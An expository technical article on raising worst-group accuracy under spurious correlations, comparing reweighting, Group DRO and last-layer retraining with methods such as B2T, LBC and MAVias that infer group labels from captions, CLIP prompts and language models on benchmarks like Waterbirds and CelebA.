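# Retraining for worst-group accuracy with group labels inferred from language

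## What is worst-group accuracy, and why do group labels help raise it?

A classifier is a model that assigns each input, such as a photograph or an online comment, to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers usually judge it by average accuracy, the share of test examples it gets right. Average accuracy can be high even when the classifier fails on a small part of the data, often because it relies on a cue that accompanies the class in most training examples but is absent or reversed in the rest. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, so it reveals these failures. Most training methods that raise it require group labels, which record the group each example belongs to, but few datasets include them. Several methods therefore infer the groups from language, using captions of misclassified images, descriptions written by people, radiology reports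 or a language model's answers.

### Four groups of birds

The usual example is Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have a water background and 95% of the landbirds a land background.

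The background is a spurious attribute, a feature that correlates with the class in the training data but does not define it. A group is all the examples that share one class and one value of the spurious attribute, so two classes and two backgrounds make four groups. The two groups that break the usual pairing of bird and background are the minority groups. The counts below come from LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*. They match the figures Sagawa and colleagues give for their own dataset, 4,795 training images in total and 56 in the smallest group, waterbirds on land. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) measured the accuracies for a conventionally trained network in *Just Train Twice*.

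| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test accuracy, standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 72.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 96.3% |

Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the model parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over all $n$ training examples, where the loss $\ell$ penalises wrong or hesitant predictions:

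$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

This objective does not discourage a model from using the background. A rule that ignored the bird and output "waterbird" for every water scene and "landbird" for every land scene would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) but wrong on every image in both minority groups.

The trained network in the table does better than that rule, but its average hides the same weakness. Weighting the four accuracies by the groups' shares of the training set gives 97.3%. If the network got every waterbird on land wrong, the average would still be about 96.5%. Worst-group accuracy takes the minimum instead:

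$$\text{WGA} = \min_{(y,a)} \; P(\hat y = y \mid \text{class } y, \text{ attribute } a)$$

Worst-group accuracy here is 72.6%. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, point out that this minimum is useful because it is a lower bound on the classifier's accuracy under any change in the mix of groups. *Change is Hard* (2023), a benchmark study covering 12 datasets, treats it as the field's usual measure but argues that worst-case precision and calibration error also matter.

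### Three more benchmarks

CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities, each with 40 labelled attributes, according to *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (2024). The task is to recognise blond hair, the spurious attribute is gender, and blond men make up under 1% of the training images.

CivilComments is a dataset of online comments to classify as toxic or non-toxic. The spurious attribute is whether a comment mentions a demographic identity, such as female, Black, Muslim or LGBTQ. Some papers merge eight identities into one yes-or-no attribute, which gives four groups, while others report the lowest accuracy among 16 overlapping groups, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

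MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the classifier must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious attribute is a negation word (*nobody*, *no*, *never* or *nothing*) in the second sentence, because 76% of the training pairs that contain one are contradictions.

| Dataset | Class | Training examples, by attribute value | |
|---|---|---|---|
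| CelebA | Not blond | Female: 71,629 | Male: 66,874 |
| CelebA | Blond | Female: 22,880 | Male: 1,387 |
| CivilComments | Non-toxic | No identity: 148,186 | Identity: 90,337 |
| CivilComments | Toxic | No identity: 12,731 | Identity: 17,784 |
| MultiNLI | Contradiction | No negation: 57,498 | Negation: 11,158 |
| MultiNLI | Entailment | No negation: 67,376 | Negation: 1,521 |
| MultiNLI | Neutral | No negation: 66,630 | Negation: 1,992 |

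These labels come from the datasets' own annotation or, in Waterbirds, from the way its makers assembled the images. Researchers treat them as the true group labels and compare everything else against them, although LaBonte and colleagues note that Waterbirds is known to contain incorrect labels.

### Three ways to use group labels

Suppose every training example carries a group label. The simplest remedy is reweighting, which gives rare groups more say in the loss. With $m$ groups, and $n_g$ examples in group $g$, upweighting by inverse frequency multiplies the loss of each example by

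$$c_g = \frac{n}{m\, n_g}$$

On Waterbirds, the loss is multiplied by 21.4 for a waterbird on land and by 0.34 for a landbird on land, so one image of a waterbird on land counts as much as 62 images of landbirds on land. Each group then contributes equally to the total loss, and the background no longer predicts the class. Upsampling draws examples from rare groups more often instead of increasing their loss, and has the same effect in expectation.

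Downsampling keeps every example in the smallest group and randomly discards examples from the others until all groups are the same size, leaving $m \times n_{\min}$ examples. Waterbirds has four groups, the smallest with 56 images, so downsampling keeps 4 × 56 = 224 of its 4,795 images. Stromberg and colleagues prove that upweighting and downsampling have the same optimal solution when data are unlimited, because both give each group an equal share in training.

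Upsampling and downsampling give different results when data is limited. A large network can memorise 56 heavily weighted images without learning anything that carries over to new ones. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, recommend trying downsampling first. In their experiments, models trained faster with downsampling and kept their accuracy over long runs, while upsampling needed more careful tuning.

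Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) does not fix the weights in advance. It minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Sagawa and colleagues keep a running set of group weights $q_1, \dots, q_m$ that sum to one. This avoids recomputing every group's loss before each step, which would be slow, and switching abruptly from one worst group to another, which makes training unstable. At each step the algorithm takes an example from some group $g$, multiplies that group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q \ell)$, where $\ell$ is the loss on the example and $\eta_q$ is a step size, and rescales all the weights to sum to one again. It then updates the network by gradient descent, scaling the step by $q_g$. Groups with high loss gain weight relative to the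 others, then lose it once the network fits them. The procedure adds less than 5% to the running time of ordinary training.

That paper's main finding was that Group DRO can lose its advantage over standard training when a network has enough parameters to fit its training data perfectly, as modern networks do. Once the loss is close to zero on every example, it is close to zero in every group, so the maximum over groups is no more informative than the average. With ordinary settings, both methods reached near-perfect training accuracy on every group in CelebA, but only 41.1% worst-group accuracy at test time. On Waterbirds, Group DRO still did better, with 76.9% against 60.0%. The networks had memorised the rare training examples instead of learning patterns that generalised.

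The solution was strong regularisation, meaning restraints that stop the network from fitting the training set perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues used two: a penalty on large parameter values, set 1,000 to 10,000 times higher than usual, and early stopping, which ends training after a few passes. A network restrained in this way must trade some groups off against others, so the choice of training objective matters. With the strong penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 21.3% under standard training but reached 84.6% under Group DRO. On CelebA the figures were 37.8% and 86.7%. The network still generalised less well on small groups than on large ones, so Sagawa and colleagues added a term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is tuned by hand. This raised Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 90.5%.

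How much these remedies improve on standard training depends heavily on who ran the baseline. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent from two papers that used the same network types.

| Source | Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | Standard | 63.7 | 47.8 | 66.4 |
| | Upweighting | 88.0 | 83.3 | 64.8 |
| | Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 |
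| Idrissi and colleagues | Standard | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 |
| | Upsampling | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 |
| | Downsampling | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 |
| | Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 |

Worst-group accuracy under standard training differs between the two papers by more than 20 points on Waterbirds and more than 30 on CelebA. Idrissi and colleagues searched a wider range of training settings and selected among them by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which probably explains much of the gap. A large improvement over standard training may therefore be due as much to a poorly tuned baseline as to the method, so comparisons are safest within one paper. On MultiNLI, though, Group DRO is well ahead of simple balancing in both papers.

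### Refitting only the last layer

The methods so far use group labels to train the whole network on the full training set. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed deep feature reweighting (DFR), which needs less computation. A neural classifier has many layers that turn the input into a list of numbers, called features, and a final linear layer that turns the features into a class. Their premise is that standard training already produces good features for both the bird and the background, and that the errors come from how the final layer weights them.

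DFR runs as follows:

1. Train the whole network on the full training set by standard training, with no group labels.
2. Take a smaller held-out set that does have group labels. Keep all of its smallest group and a random sample of equal size from each other group.
3. Freeze the network, throw away its final layer and fit a new one to this balanced set by logistic regression. An $\ell_1$ penalty, which pushes many weights to exactly zero, helps to drop irrelevant features.
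4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with ten different balanced samples and average the resulting weights.

The held-out set is normally the validation set. On Waterbirds, its smallest groups have 133 images each, so every balanced sample contains 133 images from each of the four groups, or 532 in total. In the paper's tests, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9% using group labels only for the validation images.

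Waterbirds makes such procedures look somewhat better than they would in practice. Sagawa and colleagues spread each kind of bird evenly over both backgrounds in the validation and test sets to measure accuracy on the rare groups reliably, and they warned that a validation set in practice would be as skewed as the training data. A version of the dataset in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) has a skewed validation set with only 13 waterbirds on land. A balanced sample drawn from it would contain 52 images, 13 from each group.

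### Doing without group labels

Someone has to produce the group labels, which for CivilComments means reading each comment and marking every identity it mentions. Besides cost, LaBonte and colleagues list privacy and fairness as obstacles, and these concerns are clear when the attribute is a person's gender or religion. Nobody can annotate an attribute before suspecting that it matters, either. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, Delzer and Bender (2026) conclude that group labels are rarely available in practice and that manual annotation is often infeasible. They consider the dependence of Group DRO and DFR on such labels a serious barrier to using these methods.

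Just Train Twice (JTT), the method of Liu and colleagues, avoids labelling the training set by using a model's own mistakes. It starts with standard training but stops early, when the network fits the examples that follow the spurious pattern and still misclassifies many that break it. The misclassified training examples form an error set $E$. A second network then trains from the start with those examples repeated $\lambda$ times:

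$$\lambda \sum_{(x,y)\in E} \ell(\theta; x,y) \;+ \sum_{(x,y)\notin E} \ell(\theta; x,y)$$

For Waterbirds, JTT trained the first network for 60 passes over the data and set $\lambda$ to 100. Its worst-group accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 72.6% for standard training and 91.4% for Group DRO with true group labels. Averaged over Waterbirds and three other benchmarks, JTT closed 75% of the gap between standard training and Group DRO.

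The error set only roughly approximates group labels. It contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19.1% of the set. Judging by the reported frequencies, more than half of the set must have been waterbirds on water, a majority group. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model misclassifies these images because waterbirds of any kind are fairly rare in training, and removing them from the set lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%. In another test, they swapped each image in the error set for a random one from the same group, and worst-group accuracy barely changed (86.0%). The result therefore depended on how many examples of each group received extra weight and hardly at all on which ones, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to infer groups by other means.

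JTT still needs some true group labels to choose its stopping point and $\lambda$. When these were chosen by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds dropped to 62.5%, below standard training. Group labels for a tenth of the validation set, or 119 images, were enough to prevent this, but labels for a twentieth were not. Idrissi and colleagues found the same dependence across seven training methods, which lost between 10 and 24 points on average without attribute labels in the validation set. They concluded that group labels matter more for choosing among models than for training them. LaBonte and colleagues found that JTT's starting assumption, that an early model makes more errors on minority groups than later ones, does not always hold. On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy can fall as training continues if the classes are balanced by upsampling.

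### Models that connect images and text

An inferred group label is one that a model predicts or that someone extracts from text. For images, the labels usually come from a vision-language model, which relates pictures to words. The best known is CLIP, from *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). Its image encoder and text encoder turn their inputs into vectors of the same length. Training on about 400 million image-text pairs pulled the vectors of matching images and texts together and pushed those of mismatched ones apart.

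This makes classification possible without any further training, which is why the authors call it zero-shot. The user writes one text prompt per class, typically "A photo of a {label}." with the class name filled in. CLIP encodes the image as a vector $u$ and the prompts as vectors $v_1, \dots, v_K$, and measures the cosine of the angle between $u$ and each $v_k$. A softmax function then converts the similarities into probabilities:

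$$p(k \mid \text{image}) = \frac{\exp(\cos(u, v_k)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(\cos(u, v_j)/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ is a constant from training that controls how concentrated the probabilities are on the best match. The model predicts the prompt with the highest probability.

The prompts can describe something other than the class. With one prompt for a water background and one for a land background, the same calculation sorts Waterbirds images by their spurious attribute. Tagging means deciding whether each example has a named attribute, and the tag and the known class together give the group label. The wording of the prompts affects the result. On ImageNet, a large photo collection with 1,000 classes, the "A photo of a" template raised accuracy by 1.3 points over the bare class name, and averaging over 80 different templates added another 3.5. A bare word can also be ambiguous, such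 as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. CLIP did poorly on some specialised tasks, including counting objects and detecting tumours in tissue images.

CLIP can only score text that somebody supplies, whereas a captioner takes an image and writes a sentence about it. *ClipCap* (Mokady, Hertz and Bermano, 2021) builds a captioner from CLIP and the language model GPT-2. CLIP's image encoder turns the picture into a vector, and a small network converts that vector into a short sequence of vectors in the format GPT-2 uses for words. GPT-2 continues from this prefix one word at a time until the caption is complete. The captioner is trained on images with human captions, and this training data largely determines which of the many possible descriptions it favours. A person described one picture as a man with a red helmet on a small moped, but the captioner wrote "a man riding a motorcycle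 on a dirt road". It left out the helmet, which would matter if the helmet were the spurious attribute.

Labels made this way can have two kinds of error. In a description error, the text names the wrong attribute or omits the one that matters, as when captions of misclassified waterbirds mention their plumage but not the forest behind them. In a tagging error, the attribute is right but an example gets the wrong value, such as "water" for a bird in front of bamboo.

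## How does a description of failures become a group label?

Bias-to-Text (B2T) turns a classifier's mistakes into group labels in two stages. First, a captioner describes the misclassified images, and words that recur in the captions become candidates for the attribute behind the mistakes. B2T then uses CLIP to check the candidates against the images and to sort the training set into groups by those that pass. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023) tested the method on Waterbirds and other datasets in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, and the waterbird class illustrates each step.

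### From mistakes to keywords

Kim and colleagues start with a network that has had standard training, run it on the validation set, and collect the images it gets wrong, one class at a time. The Waterbirds validation set has 266 waterbirds, half of them on land. Kim and colleagues give the network's accuracy on waterbirds as 86.7% in one place and 75.6% in another, so it misclassified somewhere between 35 and 65 of them.

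ClipCap writes a sentence about each of these images. YAKE, a keyword-extraction algorithm, then picks up to 20 keywords of one to three words from the captions. For waterbirds, the list includes "forest", "woods" and "bamboo", but also "species", "bird" and "person". Taking the most frequent words instead gave a similar list. For the 19,867 validation images in CelebA, captioning took about half an hour on one graphics card and extracting the keywords took five seconds.

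A word can recur in the captions of misclassified images simply because it recurs in every caption. B2T therefore gives each keyword $a$ a CLIP score, its mean similarity to the wrong images of the class minus its mean similarity to the correct ones:

$$s(a) = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{wrong}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{wrong}}} \cos(u_x, v_a) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{correct}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{correct}}} \cos(u_x, v_a)$$

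Here $u_x$ is CLIP's vector for image $x$ and $v_a$ its vector for the keyword. For waterbirds, "bamboo" scores 2.85, "forest" 2.27 and "woods" 2.24. "Bird" scores close to zero because every image shows one. (Two cosines cannot differ by more than 2, so the published scores must include a scaling factor, presumably 100.)

High-scoring keywords describe the minority group, not the cue the network relies on. For waterbirds, which the network associates with water, B2T returns "forest". For blond hair in CelebA, which the network associates with women, it returns "man". Splitting the data by either value of the attribute, such as "man" or "woman", gives the same groups.

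### How far to trust the score

Kim and colleagues checked the CLIP score against what they call subgroup accuracy and found a correlation of -0.95 across the keywords. They ranked the waterbird images by similarity to a keyword and computed the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen correctly classified image matches the keyword better than a randomly chosen misclassified one. A word unrelated to the errors gets 0.5, and "bamboo" got 0.29.

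This is weaker evidence than it looks, because both measures use the same similarities and the same division into correctly and incorrectly classified images. One compares averages and the other compares ranks, so they were almost bound to agree. The paper's full keyword lists, which also give an accuracy for the images attached to each word, show a looser link between score and accuracy. In CelebA's blond class, "man" has a score of 1.22 and an accuracy of 38.2%. "Player" has a lower accuracy, 27.8%, but scores only 0.42.

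B2T keeps keywords that score above 1.0, which excludes "player". That cutoff only makes sense for CLIP scores. When Kim and colleagues computed them with another vision-language model, BLIP-2, "man" still ranked first, but "player" scored 2.67 and even "face" 1.46, both above the cutoff. *Say My Name* (2024) ranks keywords using text alone. It derives a vector for the suspected bias from the captions of correctly and incorrectly classified images, then compares each keyword with that vector.

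### From keywords to groups

The remaining keywords go into prompts such as "a photo of a bird in the forest", and CLIP assigns each training image to the closest prompt. The landbird class supplies the keywords for water backgrounds, including "beach" (2.45), "water" (1.51) and "lake" (1.25). One group per keyword would split the data into many small groups, so Kim and colleagues merge the keywords into two sets, land and water. A model trained with group DRO on the four resulting groups had about the same worst-group accuracy as one trained on true group labels.

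The merging takes judgement, because someone has to recognise that bamboo, forest and woods are all land, and decide what to do with "seagull", which scores 3.10 for landbirds but names a bird. *SPELUNKA* (2026), a method for auditing vision-language models, automates part of this work by clustering synonyms such as "television" and "tv". This clustering would probably keep bamboo and forest apart, because they are not synonyms. Kim and colleagues say that B2T should help people find biases and leave the final decision to them.

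They also compared B2T's labels with those from three earlier methods, none of which uses keywords to label the images:

- JTT uses the confidence of the standard-trained network.
- Domino fits a mixture of Gaussian clusters to CLIP's image vectors, taking the network's errors into account.
- Failure Direction trains a linear classifier on CLIP's vectors to separate right predictions from wrong ones.

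B2T identified blond men, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water almost perfectly, and far better than the other methods did. One likely reason is that a classifier's mistakes are a poor sign of group membership. Fewer than a fifth of the images in JTT's error set for Waterbirds were waterbirds on land. *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (2025) is consistent with this, as it found that CLIP, given the attribute's name, labelled the attribute more accurately than a method based on the classifier's errors.

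Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, ranked the methods differently. For each group, they measured what share of a method's ten highest-ranked images belonged to that group. B2T scored 0.92 on Waterbirds and 0.64 on CelebA, while Domino scored 1.00 and 0.90. Both results can hold, because the ROC curves cover the whole ranking and this measure covers only the top of it. The whole ranking is more relevant here because Group DRO uses a label for every training example.

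### Does the captioner matter?

Kim and colleagues repeated the keyword search with four other captioners. The table shows which keywords each one found.

| Class | Keyword | ClipCap | BLIP | CoCa | BLIP-2 | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond | man | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Waterbird | forest | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Waterbird | bamboo | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Waterbird | woods | yes | – | – | yes | – |
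| Waterbird | rainforest | yes | – | – | – | – |
| Landbird | beach | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Landbird | ocean | – | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Landbird | boat | – | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Landbird | lake | yes | – | – | – | – |
| Seconds per image | | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 1.90 |

LLaVA, the slowest captioner, found the fewest of these words, while ClipCap, the fastest, found as many as any other. All five captioners found at least one word for each background, which is enough once the keywords are merged into land and water. The individual keywords and their scores are less stable. Another list in the same paper gives "forest" a score of 2.12 instead of 2.27 and omits "bamboo". Kim and colleagues suggest combining several captioners to widen the range of keywords.

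### Other ways to pick out spurious words

B2T suspects a word when it fits the wrong images better than the right ones. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, caption every training image instead of only the mistakes. Their method, Learning beyond Classes (LBC), extracts the nouns and adjectives and drops those that occur fewer than ten times. It then gives each word $a$ a spuriousness score for each class $c$:

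$$\gamma(a, c) = \tanh\left|\log\frac{\text{accuracy on class } c \text{ with } a}{\text{accuracy on class } c \text{ without } a}\right|$$

Suppose a network is right on 60% of waterbirds whose captions mention a forest and on 90% of the others. The ratio of these accuracies is 0.67, its logarithm is -0.41 and the score is 0.38. Equal accuracies give a score of 0, and the maximum is 1. On Waterbirds, the ten highest-scoring words for landbirds included "pool", "boat", "pond" and "beach". Those for waterbirds included "forest", "tree" and "branch", but also "front", "middle" and "photo", which carry little information about the background. The score is informative only if the network makes mistakes on its training data, because otherwise both accuracies would be 100% and every score would be 0.

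LBC represents each image by the scores of the words in its caption, rather than by a single attribute, and uses these scores to sort the images into three clusters. Each combination of class and cluster is an inferred group, so Waterbirds, with two classes, has six groups. LBC then retrains the network to predict both class and cluster, sampling equally from the clusters within each class, recomputes the scores, and repeats the process. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.4% to 87.3% on Waterbirds and from 45.7% to 81.2% on CelebA.

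LBC achieved these results without any true group labels. It chooses the final model by averaging validation accuracy over sets of images that share a detected word. When Zheng and colleagues used true group labels for this choice, worst-group accuracy was 88.1% on Waterbirds and 87.4% on CelebA. Choosing without them therefore lowered accuracy by less than one point on Waterbirds and about six on CelebA. JTT's accuracy on Waterbirds fell by 24 points without such labels.

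Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2024), in *MAVias*, let a language model decide which words are spurious. An image tagger with a vocabulary of 4,585 words lists what each picture shows. GPT-4o then judges whether each tag helps to define the class, as a physical part of the object does, or is irrelevant to it, as the background is. MAVias never turns the irrelevant tags into groups, which would be hopelessly numerous. It encodes each image's irrelevant tags as one vector and, through a small extra layer, converts that vector into class scores $z_{\text{tag}}$. During training, it adds these to the main network's scores:

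$$z = z_{\text{main}} + z_{\text{tag}}$$

If the tags alone point to the right class, the sum is already correct, so the loss is small and the main network learns little from that image. The main network learns more from images whose tags point to the wrong class, because it has to correct the sum. This resembles reweighting each image separately. After training, MAVias discards the extra layer. It reached 93.7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 88.7% for the best competing method that used no attribute labels.

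Sarridis and colleagues compared GPT-4o's judgements with their own decisions about which tags define the class. On Waterbirds, 96.1% of the tags GPT-4o accepted as relevant were correct, but it identified only 79.0% of the relevant tags. About a fifth of the words that describe the birds themselves were therefore treated as spurious. Worst-group accuracy nevertheless stayed high, and it was between 91.9% and 93.6% when smaller open models replaced GPT-4o.

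SSD-LLM, the method in *LLM as Dataset Analyst* (Luo, An and colleagues, 2024), begins without any signal of failure. It prompts a language model to read batches of captions and propose dimensions along which the images vary, such as location or action. The model then lists attributes for each dimension, such as water and grass for location. It classifies captions several times, and if its answers for a caption disagree, it removes a redundant attribute or adds a missing one. Finally, it assigns each caption one attribute per dimension, and each combination of attributes forms a group.

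Luo and colleagues tested these assignments on labelled photographs of human actions. After the refinement step, accuracy was 81.7% for action, 76.8% for mood and 70.5% for location. To balance the training set, they generate new images for the rare groups with a diffusion model and do not change the weights. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 69.1% to 79.1%. This is well below the results for LBC and MAVias, but JTT also reached only 71.2% in the same tests, far below the 86.7% that Liu and colleagues reported. Within the study, the discovered attributes gave 77.4%, compared with 73.8% for the dataset's true background labels under the same sampling and prompting. Luo and colleagues attribute the gain to the discovered attributes capturing more of how the images vary, which makes the generated images more diverse.

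### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Later methods have replaced keywords with full sentences or reweighting with image editing. GH-ESD, the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses sentences such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", which a list of single words cannot express. A language model proposes these hypotheses, some from its general knowledge of the task and some from captions. A vision-language model then answers yes or no for each image. Its preference for "yes" gives a score between 0 and 1:

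$$c = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

where $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ are the model's raw scores for the two answers. GH-ESD keeps a hypothesis only if the classifier's error rate rises with $c$ among images that score above 0.5. This is meant to filter out hypotheses that the vision-language model matches to the wrong images.

Zhang and colleagues repair a classifier by retraining its last layer on images that match the surviving hypotheses strongly and images that match them weakly. Worst-group accuracy was 90.4% on Waterbirds and 88.2% on CelebA. LADDER, another method based on language, reached 89.6% and 87.8%, and Domino, which clusters failures, reached 89.8% and 82.7%. The differences on Waterbirds are smaller than the variation between training runs, so describing failures in sentences had no clear advantage there over clustering them.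 The gain was clearer in object detection, where giving more weight to images of partly hidden bicycles raised average precision for bicycles from 27.2 to 33.6. Ordinary fine-tuning on bicycle images raised it only to 28.6.

Seo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *BiasEdit*, object to methods that find the opposite of the bias, as B2T does when it returns "man" for blond hair. They look for the majority attribute directly. A vision-language model lists keywords for every training image, and BiasEdit considers those that make a class more likely. From these it picks the one with the highest mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether the attribute is present reduces uncertainty about the class:

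$$\text{MI} = H(\text{class}) - H(\text{class} \mid \text{attribute})$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The method chose "water" and "forest" for Waterbirds. An image-editing model then changes the attribute or the class in each picture, for example turning a young woman into a young man. The classifier trains on both the originals and the edited copies.

This works even when the training set contains no minority examples, which makes reweighting impossible. On such a version of Waterbirds, accuracy on birds against the unusual background rose from 21.7% to 58.3%, while accuracy on the usual pairings fell from 95.1% to 91.5%. The weak point is the choice of attribute, because mutual information measures whether a feature is associated with the class, not whether it is spurious. BiasEdit excludes the class name but could still select a defining feature such as webbed feet.

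### Description errors and tagging errors

When Kim and colleagues ran ClipCap on chest X-rays, it produced captions such as "broken nose". This is a description error. Even if CLIP sorted every X-ray perfectly by that phrase, the groups would be useless, because the phrase has nothing to do with why the classifier fails. Captions of satellite images were accurate but uninformative, such as "city from the air". Kim and colleagues conclude that fields like these need a captioner trained for them.

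Description errors can also arise after captioning, when a method selects the wrong word from a good list. Seo and colleagues caused this error by switching off the mutual-information test on a dataset of faces in which age correlates with gender. Their detector then chose "snacks" for young people and "brazil" for old people. A word that appears in only one image can look perfectly associated with that image's class. With the test switched on, the detector chose "woman" and "man".

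In Zheng and colleagues' example of a tagging error, a captioner may describe a lemon on a tree as a yellow bird. "Bird" may be a good attribute for the dataset, but this image gets the wrong value for it. The remedy is a more accurate tagger, since a better list of attributes would leave the lemon mislabelled.

The two errors are more closely linked in some methods than in others. B2T uses captions only to find the keywords, then uses CLIP to assign each label from the image. If half the captions of misclassified waterbirds omit the forest, "forest" can still become a keyword, and CLIP can still tag the images whose captions omit it. LBC and SSD-LLM take the label from the caption, so every omission becomes a tagging error.

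### What the procedure cannot find

A feature that captions leave out can't produce a keyword. Zheng and colleagues note that captions rarely record size or orientation, so LBC relies on ordinary data augmentation (random changes to the training images) for those. Seo and colleagues found that pose and camera angle are hard to put into words. A fixed vocabulary creates similar gaps, and Sarridis and colleagues measured their effect by shrinking their tagger's word list. With 30% of the words, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still 91.1%, but with 20% it fell to 79.4%. The drop suggests that a few important words matter more than the length of the list.

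B2T also needs the failures to occur in the validation set. If a network classifies 72.6% of waterbirds on land correctly, as in Liu and colleagues' tests, the standard Waterbirds validation set yields about 36 misclassified images to caption, and the skewed version yields only three or four. If there were none, B2T would have no evidence that forests cause errors. LBC, MAVias and BiasEdit look for attributes in the training images, so they don't need failures in the validation set.

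A language model's general knowledge can suggest failures that captions miss. On Zhang and colleagues' object-detection benchmark, 21% of the ten highest-ranked examples were correct when the hypotheses came from captions alone, 62% when they came from general knowledge alone, and 73% when they came from both. But confirming a hypothesis still requires images, and the benchmark had too few cars largely hidden by trees to test the hypothesis that the detectors fail on them.

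## How accurately can vision-language models tag a named attribute?

The accuracy of inferred group labels depends on how well a model can tag the chosen attribute. CLIP can tag a spurious attribute well, even though it relies on such attributes when classifying objects. In *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) tested CLIP on Waterbirds without any further training. Its worst-group accuracy was 59.4% for birds and 90.6% for backgrounds, so it often got the bird wrong in images whose background it recognised.

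### Four ways to prompt CLIP

Setlur and colleagues compared four kinds of prompt. The table gives CLIP's accuracy in percent.

| Target of the prompt | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | 59.4 | 92.0 | 77.7 | 81.1 |
| Class, with an instruction to ignore the attribute | 61.4 | 92.6 | 86.7 | 90.3 |
| Class and attribute together | 57.4 | 88.2 | 78.5 | 83.1 |
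| Attribute | 90.6 | 96.3 | 95.0 | 99.2 |

The class prompts were "This is the image of a waterbird" and "This is the image of a landbird". The joint version had four prompts, one for each pairing of bird and background. The prompts for the attribute alone were "Bird in front of water" and "Bird in front of a forest".

Setlur and colleagues conclude that instructions to ignore the attribute make no substantive difference. Worst-group accuracy rose by only two points on Waterbirds, which fits that conclusion, but it rose by nine on CelebA. The weak effect on Waterbirds is unsurprising, because CLIP does not follow instructions, and a phrase about the background may pull the prompt's vector towards backgrounds. It is unclear why the same kind of prompt helped on CelebA.

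Naming the attribute can help if its value is already fixed. *PerceptionCLIP* (2023) compares classes only within the image's true context and reports a notable gain in accuracy from this. For a bird on water, the choice would be between a waterbird on water and a landbird on water, so the background favours neither prompt. The joint prompts in the table do not fix the background, so CLIP can still choose a prompt mainly because its background matches the image.

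The paper describes CelebA's class as gender and its spurious attribute as hair colour, the reverse of the usual task. This is probably a mistake, since another test gives similar figures for the usual task. In *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations*, CLIP's worst-group accuracy was 82.9% for hair colour and 97.1% for gender.

Results on the same test were less encouraging for other attributes. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 72.0% for the background and 43.2% for the bird, both far below Setlur and colleagues' figures for the same version of CLIP. A spurious attribute can also be harder to tag than the class. On MetaShift, a set of photographs in which cats are mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors, worst-group accuracy was 85.3% for the setting, which is the spurious attribute, and 90.8% for the animal. Cats and dogs are easy to recognise, while a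 photograph may give few clues about whether it was taken indoors.

### What larger models improve

Setlur and colleagues also compared three CLIP models of increasing size. In larger models, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy was narrower for the background but the same or wider for the bird. The larger models did have better features for the bird, although class prompts alone did not reveal this. When the researchers trained a linear classifier on those features using Group DRO and true group labels, worst-group accuracy rose with model size.

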